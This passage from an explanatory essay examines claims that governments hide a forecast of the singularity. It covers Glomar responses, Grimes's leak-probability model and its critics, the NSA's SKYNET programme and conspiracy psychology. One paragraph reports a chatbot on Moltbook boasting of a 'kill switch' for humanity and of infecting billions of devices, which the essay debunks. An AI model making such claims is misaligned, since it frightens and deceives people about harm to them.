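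| A witness | A name, a job that gave access, and details others can check | Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed bad forensic science at the FBI |
| A mention in another official record | A title, subject or date | The classified annex to Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI |

The last kind matters because it can reveal that a secret document exists without revealing its contents. The public part of Biden's memorandum, for example, mentions the annex. A budget request, a court filing or an inspector's report could do the same for a secret forecast of the singularity.

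Even a real record may show very little. *Random Thoughts on Intelligence Information Processing Systems*, a one-page CIA item from 1961, has a full catalogue entry, but the text the CIA provides online consists only of release stamps and codes for withheld material. This isn't evidence of a prediction, because a believer could imagine almost anything in place of the missing text.

A claim can also cite a real document that is about something else. In 2026 a chatbot on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems, posted that it had found a "kill switch" for humanity in a declassified CIA file and had infected 6.7 billion devices with it. The Blaze's *AI bot says it figured out how to kill all of mankind* traced the file to a 29-page 1983 report that Lieutenant Colonel Wayne McDonnell wrote for an Army commander. The report, which became public in 2003, is about meditation and altered states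 of consciousness and contains no method for disabling anyone. A researcher told The Blaze that users can easily edit such a chatbot's personality with written instructions, so the post isn't good evidence of a machine plot either.

Other stories have no document behind them. *Hidden for a Reason*, a blog post, describes a video clip that supposedly circulated in early 2024 and then vanished from most of the places it had appeared. In the clip, a distorted voice says of an AI system, "We taught it to improve itself." The post names no agency and does not identify the experts it says found the clip realistic. It says the clip may be fiction, but also suggests that it was a test and that people who dismiss it help keep the real story hidden.

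### Why a Glomar response proves nothing

A FOIA request may not settle the question, because an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has any such record. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

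A requester who receives a Glomar response learns that the agency considers the subject sensitive, but not whether the document exists. If an agency replied "we have nothing" whenever that was true, and gave a Glomar response only when it had something to hide, every Glomar response would reveal a secret. To prevent this, the agency has to give the same answer in both cases, even though that answer can sound like an admission.

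A reply that the agency found no records is more informative, but it covers only the files officials searched and the terms they used. A search for "singularity" could miss an analyst's 1970 report on "ultraintelligent machines". A request for "Super Intelligence" could return unrelated records, because federal agencies now use the term for ordinary AI.

People who can identify a particular document, for example by its title or reference number, can also request a mandatory declassification review, in which an agency must consider whether the document still needs to be secret. The Black Vault notes that the NSA accepts these requests for single articles from its old journal. The process doesn't help someone who has only heard a rumour.

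### Would the secret have leaked by now?

Sceptics often argue that so large a secret would have come out. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how likely that is. He assumed that each insider has a small chance of exposing the secret every year, by accident or on purpose, and that a single leak is enough. If N people know the secret and p is each person's yearly chance of exposing it, the probability that it has come out after t years is:

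L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

The part in the inner brackets is the chance that at least one insider exposes the secret in a given year. To estimate p, Grimes used three real scandals and assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years before exposure | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
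| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Flawed forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He used the lowest figure to give secrecy the best chance. With 1,000 insiders, the chance of a leak is about 0.41 per cent a year, or 11.5 per cent over thirty years. Over the same period, it is about 1.2 per cent with 100 insiders and about 70 per cent with 10,000.

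So by this model, a secret forecast known to 1,000 people would have had almost a nine in ten chance of staying secret for thirty years. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that such a secret exists should lower that estimate only to about 9 per cent after thirty years of silence. But if the FBI figure is right, exposure was more than 99 per cent likely, and the same silence should lower the estimate to about 1 in 6,000. The argument from silence therefore depends almost entirely on which figure is used, and nobody knows the correct one well.

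In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) objected that Grimes had only three cases and had guessed how many people were involved in each. Grimes's figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, and Robbins thought the true number might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, the yearly chance of a leak per person would be a hundred times higher, and a secret shared by 1,000 people would almost certainly come out within thirty years.

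Another of his objections, by contrast, is that all three secrets came out, and nobody can collect data on secrets that never did. If many have lasted, people are better at keeping them than these cases suggest. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his generous assumptions outweighed it. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosophical critique of his paper, argues that anyone who dismisses a theory because conspiracies usually fail must first show that conspiracies of the relevant kind usually fail. The secrecy claim involves an agency keeping a document classified, which agencies often do for decades.

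The paper also contained a mathematical mistake. For secrets whose keepers die or leave, the original equation could show a fall over time in the chance that the secret had already come out. In a comment to the journal titled *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, the reader nmrqip (2016) compared this to dead patients coming back to life. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the changing risk over time. The 11.5 per cent figure stands because it assumes that departing insiders are replaced. If the number of insiders instead halved every ten years, the corrected equation would give about 5 per cent.

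The economist Richard Tol commented that three cases were too few to support any conclusion. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none. Both points are reasonable, but three estimates are still a weak basis for ruling out a secret. The lack of a confession can also be used to support almost any story. Robbins, for example, heard a speaker on BBC radio use the paper as evidence for the resurrection of Christ, on the grounds that so many witnesses couldn't have kept up a lie.

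A leaked forecast might also go unnoticed. If a retired analyst announced that the government expected superintelligence in 2031, but had no papers to prove it, the date would sound like dozens of public predictions. The real scandals came to light because insiders could describe in detail what they had seen. Edward Snowden took documents from the NSA, and Whitehurst had written hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI's tests. Nobody comparable has come forward about the singularity. Silence alone doesn't disprove the secrecy claim, but the people making it still need evidence, and they have none.

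### The true facts behind the story

Von Neumann helped design the atomic bomb and Ulam worked on the hydrogen bomb, so both men knew some of the most closely guarded secrets of their time. But Ulam published their remark about a singularity in a mathematics journal, where anyone could read it.

Good's war work gives believers better support. At Bletchley Park, he worked on German military messages enciphered with a machine the British called Tunny. British engineers built Colossus to help read them, and an internal NSA history says that it "could be labeled the first true computer". The British government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, which shows that a government can hide a major advance in computing for about thirty years. Yet Good published his argument about an intelligence explosion in 1965, while Colossus was still secret. He evidently knew that he had to keep some of his ideas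 secret but was free to publish this one.

Kurzweil was one of five members of the Army Science Advisory Group, which advised the US Army on research. He disclosed this in *The Singularity Is Near* and said that the group's advice was confidential. Believers can reasonably wonder whether he discussed his forecasts with the group, but he published them in the same book, including the date he predicted for the singularity.

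SKYNET was a real NSA programme that analysed Pakistani mobile phone records to find people who travelled and made calls like terrorist couriers. It had no part in forecasting machine intelligence, but it sounds like the strongest evidence for the claim because it shares its name with the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. In 2015 the news site The Intercept published NSA slides about the programme, leaked by Snowden. One of the people it picked out was Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist whose job included interviewing al-Qaeda leaders, which is a good reason to worry about how governments use AI. Britain has also had military satellites called Skynet since 1969, fifteen years before the first film.

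These facts seem to confirm a story that films had already told. AND Magazine's *The Coming AI Intelligence Explosion And Why You Are The Problem* quotes a line from *Terminator 2* in which Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. It then turns to real police documents that Wired magazine obtained, and accuses the government of using the "Deep State playbook" against people who criticise AI.

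In one of those documents, a New York intelligence and counter-terrorism bureau warned that the effects of AI over the next five years might fuel large protests, civil unrest and violence against technology. This warning is the closest thing in the story to a hidden government forecast, since it is official, has a time frame and was leaked. But it is about how people might react to AI, and doesn't predict that machines will surpass them or take control. AND Magazine's complaint about police monitoring peaceful meetings is fair, but it doesn't depend on the singularity.

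### Headlines that mislead

*The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a March 2025 podcast interview with Ben Buchanan, doesn't support the secrecy claim, although its title resembles it. "Knows" in the title means "expects", and AGI is a much weaker prediction than a singularity. Buchanan gave his opinion under his own name to a large audience. As a former official with access to secret work on AI, he is the sort of witness who could support the claim, but he described no classified forecast.

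*America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025, is a private study that looks even more official. Harris and Harris (2025) wrote it for their company, Gladstone AI, after interviewing more than 100 specialists about how a national project might work. Asterisks replace whole passages, a note on the opening page reads "redacted text has had its length randomized", and a copy is on the government website of Prince William County, Virginia. But private authors can redact anything they write, for example to protect a source, so the asterisks don't show that an official classified the text.

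The readable parts contradict the secrecy claim. Harris and Harris write that the US government "lacks situational awareness" of what the leading American AI models can do. They think the Chinese government may sometimes know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does, because American agencies don't spy on American companies. They wanted the US government to become more involved, so they had reason to stress its ignorance, and US officials have tested more models since then. Still, their description hardly fits a government that had secretly worked out the date of the singularity.

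In June 2025 a draft of AI.gov, a federal website, appeared in a public code repository, and a headline called it "top secret". The draft described tools to help agencies use AI, and the site was due to open to the public within weeks. Early publication of an unfinished website doesn't make it Top Secret under the legal test.

Military writing can mislead in a similar way when people quote it out of context. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University website, includes a fictional scenario in which the Supreme Court lets the government seize AI companies and China makes an announcement in 2027. Officers use such scenarios to practise thinking about events that may never happen. The university published this one openly, but a screenshot of the passage might look like a leaked plan with a date.

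Some headlines about secret AI are accurate. The Washington Times (2025) quoted a CIA official saying the agency was bringing AI models onto "the high side", meaning its classified networks. But the quote is about the tools the CIA uses and isn't evidence of when it expects a singularity.

### The appeal of hidden knowledge

In his 2003 book *A Culture of Conspiracy*, the political scientist Michael Barkun described three assumptions common to conspiracy theories: nothing happens by accident, nothing is as it seems, and everything is connected. He also wrote about "stigmatized knowledge", claims that people accept as true even though universities, governments and other authorities reject them. One kind is suppressed knowledge, which the authorities supposedly know to be true but hide. Believers can then treat official rejection as a sign that a claim is correct.

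Barkun also noticed that some believers treat fiction as disguised fact because they think novelists and film-makers are revealing what they can't say openly. The singularity suits this reading unusually well because Vinge wrote both novels and a serious forecast. But he published the forecast separately and explained his reasons, so readers can find out what he believed without decoding his novels.

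Psychologists have also studied whether conspiracy beliefs support one another. According to Grimes, people who believe one conspiracy theory are often more likely to believe others. *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems* (Hagen, 2018) examines studies which claim that some people believe theories that contradict each other, and even theories that researchers have made up. The researchers behind these studies take this as support for a "monological" belief system, in which each theory supports the rest. Someone with such a system might accept the secrecy claim because they already think governments hide everything important. Even if these studies are right about people on average, they can't show why any particular person believes the secrecy claim, or whether it is true.

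Evidence changes some people's minds. Grimes cites a study in which people became less likely to believe that NASA faked the moon landings after reading scientific criticism of the theory. In a Californian study of parents, clear explanations corrected false beliefs about vaccines and autism, but the parents most firmly opposed to vaccination became even more opposed. Explaining what SKYNET did might therefore persuade someone who has only seen the name in a headline, but probably not someone who already sees every denial as part of the plot.

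In October 2025, Will Douglas Heaven applied the comparison to the AI industry itself, describing AGI in an MIT Technology Review essay as the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time. He argued that the idea is vague enough to survive failed predictions and that it lets believers feel they have seen a truth others miss. Both criticisms have some force. Forecasters have moved their dates many times, and executives often predict AGI without saying what would count as achieving it.

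But the comparison leaves out part of the definition Grimes uses. In that definition, from the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, a conspiracy theory explains events by the schemes of powerful people who try to conceal their role. AI companies announce that they are trying to build AGI, raise money for it and publish test results. Their forecasts may be wrong or self-serving, but outsiders can compare them with what the systems do. Although not all of them do, people who expect AGI can also name evidence that would change their minds, such as several years in which larger models stopped improving.

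The secrecy claim fits the definition much better, because it depends on officials concealing what they know. That doesn't make it false, since Grimes deliberately chose a definition that allows for true theories, and his examples include real conspiracies. PRISM differs from the secret forecast because Snowden produced the documents.
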